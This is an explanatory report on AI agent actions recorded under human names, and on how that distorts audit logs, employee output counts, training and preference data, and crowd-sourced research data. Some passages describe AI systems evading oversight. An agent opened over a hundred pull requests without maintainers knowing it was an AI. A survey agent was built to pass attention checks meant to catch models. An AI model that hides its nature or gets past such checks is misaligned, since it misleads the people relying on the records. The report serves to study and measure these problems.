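# Agent actions recorded as human decisions, and what they do to later feedback data

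## What does it mean to record an agent's action as a human decision?

Most computer systems log who did what, and most of them identify the "who" by account name. This worked tolerably well when the account holder was also the person using the account. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps, with little or no human input between them. It often does this while logged in as the person it works for, so the log records that person's name. A misattributed record is a log entry or data point that attributes a model's action or judgment to a person. Employers assess staff from activity logs, and AI developers train models on records of what people chose, so a wrong name in a log can become false evidence of what people do or prefer.

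In *The Attribution Problem*, the developer kody-w (2026) describes one such case that happened to him. In late January 2026, the open-source project Gastown accepted 338 lines of code under his name. He had written none of them, and he learned of the change weeks later, when someone mentioned it to him. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had written the code while running on his computer.

*Claude Code Can Fork, Branch, Write Go, Test, and Submit PRs* (kody-w, 2026) describes the ordinary steps the agent took. The agent used a command-line tool for GitHub, the site that hosts the project, and the tool already held kody-w's login. It copied the project into his account and wrote a dark colour theme across six files in the programming language Go, though kody-w mostly writes Python. It then added tests, uploaded the result and opened a pull request, a proposed code change that a project's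 maintainers can accept or refuse. The maintainers reviewed the change and merged it.

Every author field in the resulting record holds the account owner's name. Git, which stores the project's history, attaches an author and a committer to each saved change (a commit), and it copies both from the name and email address in the machine's settings. GitHub then matches the email address to an account, lists its owner as a contributor and adds the work to the owner's contribution graph, a public calendar of activity. The only trace of the agent is the line "Generated with Claude Code" in the pull request description. A maintainer who reads that line learns that the agent did the work, but a program that counts commits by author will credit the owner, because no author field contains the disclosure.

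### Four roles under one name

In that record, one name covers at least four roles: requesting the work, choosing the particular action, executing it and approving it. A person who edits a file by hand and saves it fills all four, so a single "user" field was enough. With a nightly backup job, a machine executes what a person chose in advance. An agent both chooses the action and executes it. If a user asks for a dark theme, the model decides which files to change, how to change them, and perhaps whether to send the result to strangers.

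At Gastown, Claude Code chose the action and executed it, and the maintainers approved the merge. It is less clear who asked for the agent's work on kody-w's machine, or whether anyone approved its commands. He writes that he "wasn't involved at all", and neither of his posts describes the instruction that started the session. The name in the log may fit one of the four roles (asking, choosing, approving or executing) or none of them.

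Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, a post by a vendor of login software, makes a similar division. Auth0 wants investigators to be able to find out who authorised an action, which agent or workflow executed it, how the agent got access, and whether a human approved. The list doesn't include who chose the action. Someone tracing a data leak may not need to know that, but someone trying to learn what people prefer does, because preference data is supposed to record people's choices.

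Naming the agent in the record helps less if nobody defines which role the name stands for. Git users can append a "Co-authored-by" line to a commit, a convention that began with pair programming. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), commits by its cloud-based Copilot coding agent name Copilot as author and the person who gave it the task as co-author. *Attribute AI-assisted commits with co-authors*, a guide from the software consultancy SSW, advises developers to add themselves as co-authors to show that they reviewed and approved the agent's work. Claude Code names the model as co-author. A co-author may therefore have asked for the code, approved it or written it.

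The word "user" has the same problem. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes a log format in which the "user" field holds the person who initiated the event, while separate fields mark the actor as an agent and identify its session. This format records those three facts well for GitHub's own agent. But when Claude Code logged in as kody-w, GitHub received ordinary requests that carried his credentials.

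### How much a person was involved

Roles leave open how much attention a person gave. A rough scale has five steps:

1. A person produced the work or judgment unaided.
2. A model produced a draft and a person edited it.
3. A person read the model's output and approved it unchanged.
4. A person approved it without reading it.
5. No person was involved.

The order isn't perfect, because someone who corrects one comma in a draft and never reads the rest would be recorded at step 2 but is actually close to step 4. In most systems, steps 3 and 4 also leave the same approval record, a log entry showing that an agent's proposed action was allowed. Git's author field, if left at its default, can be the same for all five steps. The Gastown change belongs at step 5 on kody-w's side, and the maintainers' decision to merge it belongs at step 3 if they read the code.

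Organisations use most of this range. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit computer security association, and the company Token Security, 53% of organisations said they let agents work alone on low-risk tasks and reviewed the riskier actions. Another 24% kept a person involved in most tasks, and 13% reported full autonomy. These answers describe policy, so a single log entry from any of these organisations could still come from any step of the scale.

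### How the wrong name gets into the log

An agent's action is most easily recorded as a person's when the agent runs on that person's machine and inherits their settings, as happened with the Gastown change. Poehnelt, in *Agent Identity for Git Commits*, notes that agents use the developer's git identity by default, and shows how to give a bot its own name and email address for a single command. Many people won't take that extra step.

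Some coding tools now label commits made with AI automatically, but others do not. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that commits made with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, looked exactly like human work until early 2026. Codex now adds a co-author line, which users can switch off. Claude Code adds one too, and *You can disable AI attribution in Claude Code commits* (Velazquez, 2026) gives a short setting that removes it for people who want a "clean commit history". According to SSW's comparison, developers who use GitHub Copilot or the coding tool Cursor have to set up the label themselves. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a human wrote the commit. Labels can also be wrong. TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'* reports that Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, began crediting Copilot as co-author even on commits where the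 developer had not used it, until Microsoft reversed the change.

Delegated access tokens have the same effect without a shared machine. A service issues a token, which is a string of characters, when a person agrees to let an application act for them, and the application sends it with each request. Auth0 gives the example of a user who asks an agent to fetch the latest sales pipeline from Salesforce, a customer database, and summarise it. The agent calls Salesforce with the user's token, so the audit trail looks as if the user had opened the records. An agent can keep doing this in the background after the user has consented once. Auth0 sells a remedy, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but the mechanism follows from how such tokens work.

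People also knowingly submit model output under their own names, from personal accounts. Paid annotators do this when they paste in a chatbot's answer as their own judgment. Sometimes the account doesn't belong to a person. According to TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*, an agent named Kai Gritun created a GitHub account on 1 February 2026 and opened 103 pull requests across 95 projects within two weeks. Maintainers merged several of them, some into widely used projects, without knowing they were dealing with an AI system.

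Coding agents commonly ask for permission before they edit a file or run a command, and a person who tires of being asked can tell the agent to stop asking. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, Claude Code logs each decision as "accept" or "reject", whether a person clicked or a rule matched. A second field, "source", is meant to tell these apart. It reads "config" for most automatic decisions, "user_temporary" when a person said yes for the moment, and "user_permanent" when a person chose "Yes, and don't ask again". An analyst who keeps the first field and drops the second ends up counting the rules' decisions as human ones.

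Keeping both fields doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a developer permanently allows one kind of command and the agent then runs it 200 more times. In an interactive session, the log will contain one entry marked "user_permanent" and 200 marked "config". In a non-interactive session, such as one started by a script, all 201 will be marked "user_permanent". Versions of Claude Code before 2.1.216 also logged a failed permission request as "user_reject", so a software fault could be mistaken for a person's refusal. Similarly, Claude Code logs a "user_prompt" event even on turns that it starts itself. Anthropic documents all of this, but anyone who receives an export of the log and takes the field names literally could misread these entries.

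### What the records are used for later

A misattributed record does harm mainly when someone treats it as evidence about people. kody-w notes that recruiters look at contribution graphs, and his now shows Go code for a project he never worked on. The same 338 lines could enter a training corpus, the text and code a model learns from, as a sample of human programming. Product teams also collect implicit feedback, meaning they infer people's judgments from behaviour, such as keeping or undoing an edit, instead of asking. If an agent decided to keep the edit, that feedback reflects the agent's judgment rather than a person's.

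Preference data, which record which of two or more outputs someone judged better, are the most direct use of human judgment in training. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on reinforcement learning from human feedback, that developers want these data because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can tell a better answer from a worse one far more easily than they can write a good one. In the classic set-up, an annotator talks to a model, sees two possible replies and marks a preference, often on a scale of five or eight steps. Chat products also sometimes show ordinary users two replies, or offer a thumbs up and a thumbs down. The image generator Midjourney offers several pictures and records the user's pick as the data point.

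Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs. Each training example holds a prompt, the reply that someone chose and the reply that they rejected. Developers usually reduce even finer ratings to a choice of one reply over the other at this stage. Training adjusts the reward model until it tends to score the chosen reply higher. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. No person has to judge the new replies. The reward model stands in for human judgment, which it learned about from the labels.

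If a model made the choice under a person's name, the reward model learns that model's preferences, and the training example doesn't show this. The result isn't necessarily bad, since developers also train on AI feedback deliberately, and Lambert counts it among the data sources known to improve models. But a developer who knows that a label came from a model can check it or give it less weight. Lambert also describes preference collection as one of the most opaque parts of the process. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Approval records and merged pull requests have the right form for preference data because they contain a proposal and a yes or no. The claim that developers train reward models on misattributed records is an inference from that form.

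It also matters which part of a record is wrong. At Gastown the authorship is wrong, so the record can't safely be used in a dataset of human-written Go. But if the maintainers read the code, the verdict "accepted" is a human decision, and the record can safely be used in a dataset of accepted and refused changes.

### How many organisations can tell the difference

Baron (2026) found that 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish what their agents do from what their people do. The figure comes from an online survey of 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026, conducted for the Cloud Security Alliance report *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*. Aembit, which sells identity software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

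In the survey behind the Cloud Security Alliance's press release *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 32% of respondents said that they could tell the two apart "very clearly". The headline omits "very", and the remaining 68% includes anyone who could tell them apart fairly well. About 18% of respondents reported not using agents, so part of the 68% may have had no agent actions to distinguish. And 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever initiated it. Some respondents could do this without being able to tell agents and humans apart very clearly, since finding out who started a task, with some digging, is easier than seeing at a glance who chose each step.

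The answers about logins bear more directly on misattribution. Baron found that 31% of organisations let agents operate under a human user's identity, 43% use shared or generic service accounts, and 36% give agents an identity of their own. Respondents could name more than one arrangement, and many evidently did. The survey shows that the conditions for misattributed records are common, but it can't supply a rate of such records, because an organisation with one agent on one employee's login counts as much as an organisation with thousands. Although 31% let agents operate under a user's identity, only 6% assign responsibility to the person who initiated the task when an agent does something unintended.

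## How much agent work is credited to people, and what does that do to performance reviews?

Nobody can count misattributed records directly, because one with no trace of the agent looks the same as an accurate record of human work. But researchers can look for agent work that left some trace and check whose name is in the author field. Open-source software suits this best because anyone can read a project's whole history, while employers mostly keep their logs private.

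Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an index of more than 180 million repositories (a repository holds a project's files and their history). They looked for twelve coding agents and sorted the traces into four types:

- **Type A, the agent's own account.** The agent commits under a fixed name and email address. OpenHands, an open-source agent, works this way.
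- **Type B, a phrase in the commit message.** The message credits the tool, but the author field can name anyone. The online coding platform Replit left 385,668 commits of this kind by December 2024.
- **Type C, a suffix on a person's name.** Users of the tool Aider appear in the log as themselves plus "(aider)". The search found 355 such developers and 25,215 commits.
- **Type D, a settings file only.** The project contains instructions for an agent, but almost no commit mentions it. GitHub Copilot's file turned up in 92,276 projects, and its name in fewer than 0.5% of commits.

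Only Type A gives the agent a separate line in a count by author.

Searching for Claude Code's commits by author misses most of them. In a snapshot from October 2025, 28,154 commits had the agent's email address in the author field. Adding the commits whose messages credit Claude brought the total to 850,157, so the author search had found 3.3% of them. The other 822,000 or so list a different author, who will usually be the developer, since Claude Code usually runs on a developer's machine. In the next snapshot, from April 2026, the author search found 4.0%.

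Khosravani and Mockus checked 80 message matches from the October snapshot by hand, across several agents, and found that 75% were correct. But even if a quarter of the Claude Code matches were wrong, fewer than 5% of the correct ones would name the agent as author. Most of the correct matches also seem to be the agent's work rather than human work with a little help. They judged only seven of 146 correct message matches to be human commits with an agent credited as co-author.

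All these commits disclose the agent somewhere. The total of 850,157 is a minimum because it leaves out every commit whose owner had switched the label off.

### Commits and pull requests show different agents

Someone who counts pull requests gets an almost completely different picture. AIDev, a public dataset, lists 932,791 pull requests by five agents from December 2024 to July 2025. Khosravani and Mockus compared it with their own commit counts, which run a few months longer:

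| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the census |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex is the largest agent in one column and nearly absent from the other, and Claude Code is the reverse. Khosravani and Mockus attribute this to workflow. Codex and Cursor mostly work in the cloud and submit a pull request. Many projects then "squash" it, meaning GitHub combines its commits into one new commit, and the agent's name drops out of the project's history. Codex also didn't label its commits until early 2026, so squashing often had little credit to remove. Claude Code tends to commit directly, without a pull request, and credits itself in the commit message.

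The two methods also find different projects. For the period AIDev covers, the commit search found 7,102 repositories using Claude Code, while AIDev has 1,915. The pair estimate that counting pull requests misses 79% of the Claude Code adopters found through commits. But the commit search found only 37 of AIDev's 84,704 Codex repositories.

Pull requests and commits also differ in the kind of work they record. Devin, an agent that developers give whole tasks to, leaves plenty of both. New features made up 45% of its pull requests with a recognisable type but 21% of its commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of those pull requests and 46% of the commits. The two samples come from different projects, which may explain some of the gap. Still, an employer who looks at only one kind of record could misjudge what agents do as well as how much.

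### How 22% and 3% can both be right

Published figures for the use of coding agents in open source range from about 3% to nearly 30%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what was counted.

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) checked 128,018 active GitHub projects of reasonable size for any sign of an agent up to February 2026. A project counted if it had an agent's settings file, or even one commit that an agent had signed or that belonged to an agent's pull request. The study found such files, or instructions to Git to ignore them, in 15,467 projects, and agent commits but no files in another 12,951. Together these are 22.20% of the projects.

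Robbes and colleagues' upper figure, 28.66%, allows for projects that use agents but have neither settings files nor visible agent commits. Only 61% of the projects with settings files also had visible agent commits. The researchers assumed the same share would hold for adopters without settings files, so the 12,951 they could see would represent about 21,220. They call this a very rough approximation, because nobody can observe the missing projects.

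The 3% figure is a share of commits, from a scan of 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the most depended-on software packages. In the year to 29 July 2026, these repositories received 589,798 non-merge commits, of which 17,279 (2.93%) carried an explicit AI marker. A project with one marked commit in a thousand is a full adopter on the first measure, while the second counts only its marked commits.

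Counting the scan's results by project removes most of the disagreement. Of its 3,533 repositories with any activity that year, 687 (19%) had at least one marked commit. That is not far below the 22% that Robbes and colleagues found with a different sample and more kinds of evidence. Use is also very uneven. The median active repository had no marked commits, and ten repositories supplied 41% of all marked commits.

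The 2.93% is also an average over a year in which the monthly rate rose from 0.48% to 5.32%. Khosravani and Mockus found a rate of 6.7% for March 2026, but they measured it as a share of human and agent commits in projects that already had at least one agent commit, so their figure should be higher.

Declared use is a minimum in all these counts, because some agents add no label and users can switch off the labels that others add. Some developers also let an agent write the code and then commit it by hand, and Robbes and colleagues state that their method counts such commits as human. Even when people declared AI involvement, the author field mostly still named a person. In the scan of critical packages, 73% of the marked commits credited AI only as a helper.

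In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-generated Python functions without relying on markers. They applied it to more than 30 million commits and estimated that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. The gap between 29% and 3% is not a measure of concealment, because the classifier looks for any AI-generated code, whether or not an agent was involved, and it makes errors. The unit is again different, since one commit can contain many functions or none.

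### Why developers disclose or stay silent

How much declared AI use understates actual use seems to depend mostly on the tool. In *The AI Attribution Paradox*, Kraishan (2025) sorted the messages of 14,300 commits from 7,393 repositories by how clearly they credited AI. An explicit statement that a tool had written or helped write the code appeared in 29.5% of commits overall, 80.5% of those that mentioned Claude, and 9.0% of those that mentioned Copilot.

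The paper also reports "widespread AI usage" in 95.2% of commits, but its sample can't show how common AI use is. Kraishan found the commits by searching GitHub for the names of AI tools, so nearly all of them were bound to mention one. Many have messages like "Adding Copilot support", where the developer may have written every line by hand. The sample is more useful for comparing tools, though the same problem probably lowers Copilot's share, since people write a lot of code that connects to Copilot.

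Kraishan interprets the pattern as impression management, in which developers want to be open but worry about how colleagues will see code that a model wrote. This is plausible, but Kraishan inferred the motives from messages and didn't ask the developers. The tools' different default settings offer a simpler explanation for much of the gap, because two equally honest developers who use different tools and never change the defaults will leave very different records.

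The timing fits the default explanation better. Explicit credit in the sample rose from 6.0% in July 2025 to 58.9% in September, which is very fast for a change in social norms. In the critical packages, Claude Code's co-author lines rose from 97 a month in December 2025 to 2,037 in March 2026, while Cursor's rose from 1 to 48 and Copilot's from 1 to 2. If developers in general had become more open, the other tools' counts should have risen more.

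Some developers do deliberately leave agents uncredited. Robbes and colleagues found developers who wrote long instructions telling Claude Code not to sign its commits, and one set-up that automatically stripped the labels Codex had added. They also suspect that a sizeable group commits by hand just to check the agent's work first. These people aren't trying to hide the agent's role, but the log still doesn't record it.

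Developers who openly credit AI appear to face little penalty in code review. Kraishan compared 311 pull requests that explicitly credited AI with 2,897 that only mentioned it. The first group received an average of 3.68 comments, compared with 3.05 for the second, and a somewhat larger share of its comments were questions. The number of formal reviews didn't differ significantly, and the tone was close to neutral in both groups. But both groups named an AI tool, so the comparison can't show how reviewers would have treated the same code if its author hadn't mentioned AI.

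### When the "human" group contains agents

When people don't disclose that they used an agent, it is hard for researchers to find a sample of human work to compare with agents' work. Many studies take their sample from AIDev, which includes 6,618 pull requests labelled as human. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), which introduced the dataset, drew these from popular repositories and excluded pull requests identified as created by coding agents. In practice, the "human" label means that AIDev's rules didn't detect an agent.

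Those rules depend on the tool. AIDev identifies Copilot and Devin by their bot accounts, but it identifies Claude Code only by the credit line, because that agent works under the developer's account. A pull request made with Claude Code can therefore qualify for the human sample if the developer turns the credit line off.

Several groups have checked how often something like this happened. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) searched all 6,618 for explicit signs, such as "Generated with" lines and links to agent sessions, and found them in 334 (5.0%). A classifier that Ghaleb trained on writing style flagged more. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) examined a sample of 200 and estimated that 5.5% showed AI involvement that AIDev had missed (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 8.9%).

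Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, removed far more pull requests (1,044, or 16%). Most of the difference is probably due to definitions, because they also removed ordinary bots, such as programs that update a project's dependencies, whose share Rahman and colleagues put at 21%. For AI, the two direct estimates agree on about 5%, but both cover only work that left a trace. Duma and colleagues also found over a thousand mislabeled review comments, where an automated reviewer had an account of the type "User".

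AIDev's agent labels have errors too. *Will It Survive?* (2026) excluded five pull requests that the dataset lists as both agent and human. Rahman and colleagues describe an audit of 325 agent pull requests. A person had made all the substantive changes in 6.2% of them, and a person and an agent had both made substantive changes in 21.8%.

If agent work credited to people is similar to other agent work, it makes the measured difference between the "human" and agent groups too small. When agents did a share *c* of the work in the "human" group, the measured difference is (1 − *c*) times the true one, so a 5% share reduces it by only 5%.

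Mislabelling on the scale that the audits found can't reverse the code-survival result in Rahman and colleagues. With each pull request counted once, later edits had changed 28.0% of agents' lines and 34.5% of people's lines by the end of 2025. If 5.5% of the human pull requests were really agents' work, and their lines changed at the agents' rate, the true human rate would be 34.9% and the gap would grow from 6.5 to 6.9 percentage points. Even in the implausible case that 8.9% were agents' work and later edits changed every one of their lines, the true human rate would be 28.1%, still just above the agents' rate.

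The untraced share could still be well above 8.9%, and an audit of markers can't rule that out. Hidden agent work may also differ from the labelled kind. If the developers who commit agent work by hand also check it most carefully, the best-supervised agent work is counted as human work. Labelled agent work would then look worse than agent work as a whole, and removing the cases with visible markers would not fix that.

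Studies of whole projects have a related weakness. *Augmentation with Dilution* (Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek, 2026) followed 11,097 repositories as they adopted coding agents at different times. It found almost no change in the number of human contributors, but a fall in the human share of participation, including a drop of 3.7 percentage points in the share of newcomers. This design relies on knowing when each project adopted an agent. If some projects that appeared not to have adopted one already had, the estimated effects would probably be too small.

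### What an output count measures

An employer who counts commits or pull requests per person is in the same position as these researchers, but someone's pay may depend on the result. Before agents, such counts were a crude but usable sign of how much a developer had done. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) gives an idea of what these counts show now, following 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI.

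Pull requests per developer doubled. The total volume reached 3.1 times its level in early 2025, and AI had written about 90% of the pull requests by then. The extra work doesn't seem to have been poor, since pull requests that undo earlier changes grew more slowly than pull requests in general (1.4 times against 1.8 times per developer, at April 2026 levels of AI use). This is fairly weak evidence of quality, though, because a team can keep a mediocre change for years.

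In a firm like this, a person's count mostly shows how many tasks they gave to an agent and got accepted. Doing that well takes skill, because the person has to pick the tasks, describe them and notice when the result is wrong. But the count also depends on which tools they may use, how much they may spend on them, and how easily their team's work splits into small tasks. A manager would learn very little by comparing a person's count with the same person's count from two years earlier.

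Counting changes by author leaves out the work of reviewing them. At the same firm, the number of developers acting as reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each roughly doubled. The firm coped partly by accepting more changes without human review. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. After the order, pull requests by AI took around 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to acceptance.

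In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 survey respondents said that more pull requests needed review since AI-written ones had become common in their projects. A developer who spends the week carefully reviewing colleagues' agent-written pull requests may submit fewer than those colleagues do, and a ranking by output would then put the reviewer at the bottom.

Counts also inflate by different amounts at different stages of the process. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with data on their use of AI tools, and compared adopters with similar developers. Autocomplete raised commits by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the paper, the same developers worked on only 50% more projects and made 30%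 more releases.

An adopter makes 2.8 times as many commits but only 1.3 times as many releases, so the number of commits behind each release more than doubles. A manager who uses commits to measure finished products would greatly overestimate the improvement. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so extra AI work is a poor substitute for the remaining human steps. They also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

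One of the two productivity studies reports doubled output and the other a modest gain, but they measure different things. A firm can merge twice as many pull requests and still release only a little more software.

This suggests counting releases or customers' use of the product instead. Those figures are harder to inflate, but they usually reflect a team's work rather than one person's. Commits and pull requests are popular for individual reviews because each has one name attached, but that name is now the least reliable part of the record.

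The recorded author can depend on which tool a developer uses. If an employer counts work by author, a developer who gives a task to Claude Code normally gets full credit, while one who gives a task to Copilot's cloud agent gets none, even if both put in the same effort.

Crediting a developer for an agent's work is reasonable when a bonus is tied to delivery, since the employer may not care who wrote the code as long as it is good. It works less well when the employer wants to know what the developer can do, such as fix the system during an outage, train a junior colleague, or take over a project in an unfamiliar language. For instance, the Gastown code under kody-w's name would mislead anyone hiring a Go programmer.

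### Is there evidence of harm to actual reviews?

Very little evidence directly shows how crediting agent work to people affects performance reviews. The firm that ordered doubled output is a documented case of an employer setting a target in units that agents can inflate. An order like that also gives people a reason to split one change into several. But the productivity studies measure commits, pull requests, reviews and releases, so any effect on ratings, promotions or dismissals is an inference. The inference is fairly safe wherever an employer ranks people by raw counts, though it is unclear how many employers do so and how much weight they give the counts.

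There is even less evidence about reviews that managers write with AI. A manager could ask a model to draft an appraisal from an employee's activity log and sign the draft unchanged. The appraisal would then also be a misattributed record, because it presents the model's judgment as the manager's. The model would have based that judgment on records that may already credit the agent's work to the employee. A later reader could not detect either problem from the appraisal alone. How often this happens, and whether it raises or lowers ratings, is unknown.

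The firm in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* labels pull requests that AI created, so it can separate most agent work from the rest. It could check whether people with a high share of labelled work receive better ratings than colleagues whose projects turned out equally well, and whether people who do a lot of reviewing receive worse ones. An employer without such labels would first have to work out which of its records are wrong.

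## How much of what paid annotators submit comes from models?

People who pay for human judgments usually care more than employers do about whether a model did the work, because they are paying for a person's judgment. Researchers and AI developers buy many of these judgments through crowd work, which is short online tasks on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. The platform records each answer under the worker's account, so if a chatbot supplied the answer, the dataset wrongly attributes it to the worker.

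### The first estimates, from 2023

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, looked for model-written answers about half a year after ChatGPT came out. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words, and collected 46 summaries from 44 workers. To identify the model-written ones, they trained a classifier on summaries that people had written for an earlier version of the task, before ChatGPT existed, and on summaries that they generated themselves with ChatGPT.

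They estimated that workers had used models for 33% to 46% of the summaries. The low end comes from the 15 summaries that the classifier flagged at a cut-off of 98% probability, and the high end from the 21 it flagged at 50%. Because there were so few summaries, the two confidence intervals together run from 20% to 61%. As a check, they used keystroke records to identify five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything, and the classifier had labelled all five as human-written.

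Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task on Prolific that July and again got about a third, this time from 168 summaries. They then divided 720 workers at random into nine groups to see what would reduce model use. Some workers got a hint to use their own words, some got a direct request not to use a model, and some got neither. The researchers also showed some workers the text as an image and blocked copying and pasting for others. The classifier gave these estimates of model use:

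| Request to workers | No barrier | Text as an image | Copy-paste blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Hint | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either barrier lowered the estimate to about 16%, while each measure alone lowered it much less. Asking workers afterwards missed most of the use. Strict rules, such as flagging an impossibly fast finish or pasted scraps of ChatGPT's interface, caught 31 workers, but only 11 of them admitted using a model. The measures also had drawbacks. Blocking copy-paste removes one of the best signs of model use, and workers who got the direct request wrote summaries with fewer of the abstract's key terms.

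### Why later figures run from 1% to 84%

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They flagged participants who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk figure probably reflects the state of that platform as much as the appeal of AI. Of the participants there, 40.8% came from closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

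The Prolific figure fell from 8% to zero after a request not to use AI, but 8% of 50 is only four people, so the drop could be chance. When Xu and Malkin blocked copy-paste for another group on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% still seemed to have used a model. Also, 29.4% of the responses were of very low quality, such as a bare "yes" to an open question, so the block seems to have replaced some AI answers with poor ones.

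People sometimes copy a word to look it up, so copying and pasting is easy to overinterpret as a sign of AI use. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution* reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Xu and Malkin don't treat a single copy or paste as evidence of AI use.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examined the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. The records covered 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. The researchers used a language model to check every exchange that took place during a task and classify whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer. ChatGPT had done so in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00%, and the rate didn't rise over the three years.

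The choice of task probably explains most of the gap between 1% and a third. Veselovsky and colleagues picked summarisation because it is laborious for people and easy for models. The Prolific records cover more than 127,000 studies, most of which presumably gave workers less reason to open a chatbot. The 1% leaves out other AI services, though 76.5% of the workers used at least one of these more than once a month. But weekly ChatGPT users probably rely on it more than the average worker does. The true rate on Prolific could therefore be somewhat higher or lower, but only a great deal of hidden use would bring it near the 2023 figures.

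Workers also differed widely in how often they used ChatGPT. Although 68.4% of them had used it on at least one submission, 21 people (5%) accounted for 64.1% of the assisted submissions. Even these 21 used it on about one submission in 18, going by the published totals. When a small team produces a dataset, the share of assisted submissions therefore depends heavily on who is on the team. Ten people drawn at random from such a pool have about a 60% chance of including none of the heaviest-using 5%.

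Payment records don't help identify AI-assisted work, because requesters approved 99.6% of it and 99.7% of the rest. Sehgal and colleagues also looked at assisted submissions in studies whose instructions clearly prohibited AI. Requesters had paid for all 60 that had a payment decision.

### What researchers notice

For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers they thought a model had written. Many of the 100 had used crowd workers in AI development, 58 to evaluate model outputs and 38 to help train models.

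The 44% is a share of researchers, not of answers, and researchers who never checked count as having seen nothing. The figure was 60% among researchers with more than five years of experience, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew better what to look for. People who worry about the problem were also more likely to take the survey.

The signs researchers relied on are also weak. The two most common were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. In the 2025 *Communications of the ACM* version of the Prolific study, Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro report that workers who admitted using a model finished 21.9% faster. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, the suspected AI users took longer than the others (a median of 606 seconds against 372), though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

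More than half of the 44 researchers removed the suspicious answers, 12 (27.3%) kept them with a flag, and six (13.6%) kept them without any special treatment. Researchers could report more than one approach. In those six cases, the researcher suspected the misattribution, but anyone who uses the data later has no way of knowing. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself, which the instructions didn't forbid.

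### Agents that take the whole survey

A worker who consults a chatbot still reads the task and decides what to submit. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* calls this partial mediation and distinguishes it from full delegation, in which an AI agent does everything.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, showed that an AI agent can complete an entire survey and get past the usual safeguards. He built the agent on OpenAI's o4-mini model and gave it an invented person's age, education, income and home state. It kept track of its earlier answers and made plausible typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, which are questions meant to catch respondents who aren't reading. In one question, Westwood told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits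 of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time.

This says nothing about how many such agents are at work. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the threat and runs different risks together. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the answer. Still, the counts from 2026 mostly support them, except on Mechanical Turk. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents on ten platforms and found agents at rates of 11% to 16% on Mechanical Turk and 1% or less everywhere else. Even the detected cases looked more like old-fashioned bots than like language models. Prolific employs two of this study's researchers as well, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

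In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) found higher rates with a different set of five tests. The share of respondents who failed at least one ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. But 2.4% of people who took the survey in person failed too, and the Prolific rate wasn't significantly different from theirs. Some of the online respondents who failed may also have been people who pasted text or looked up answers.

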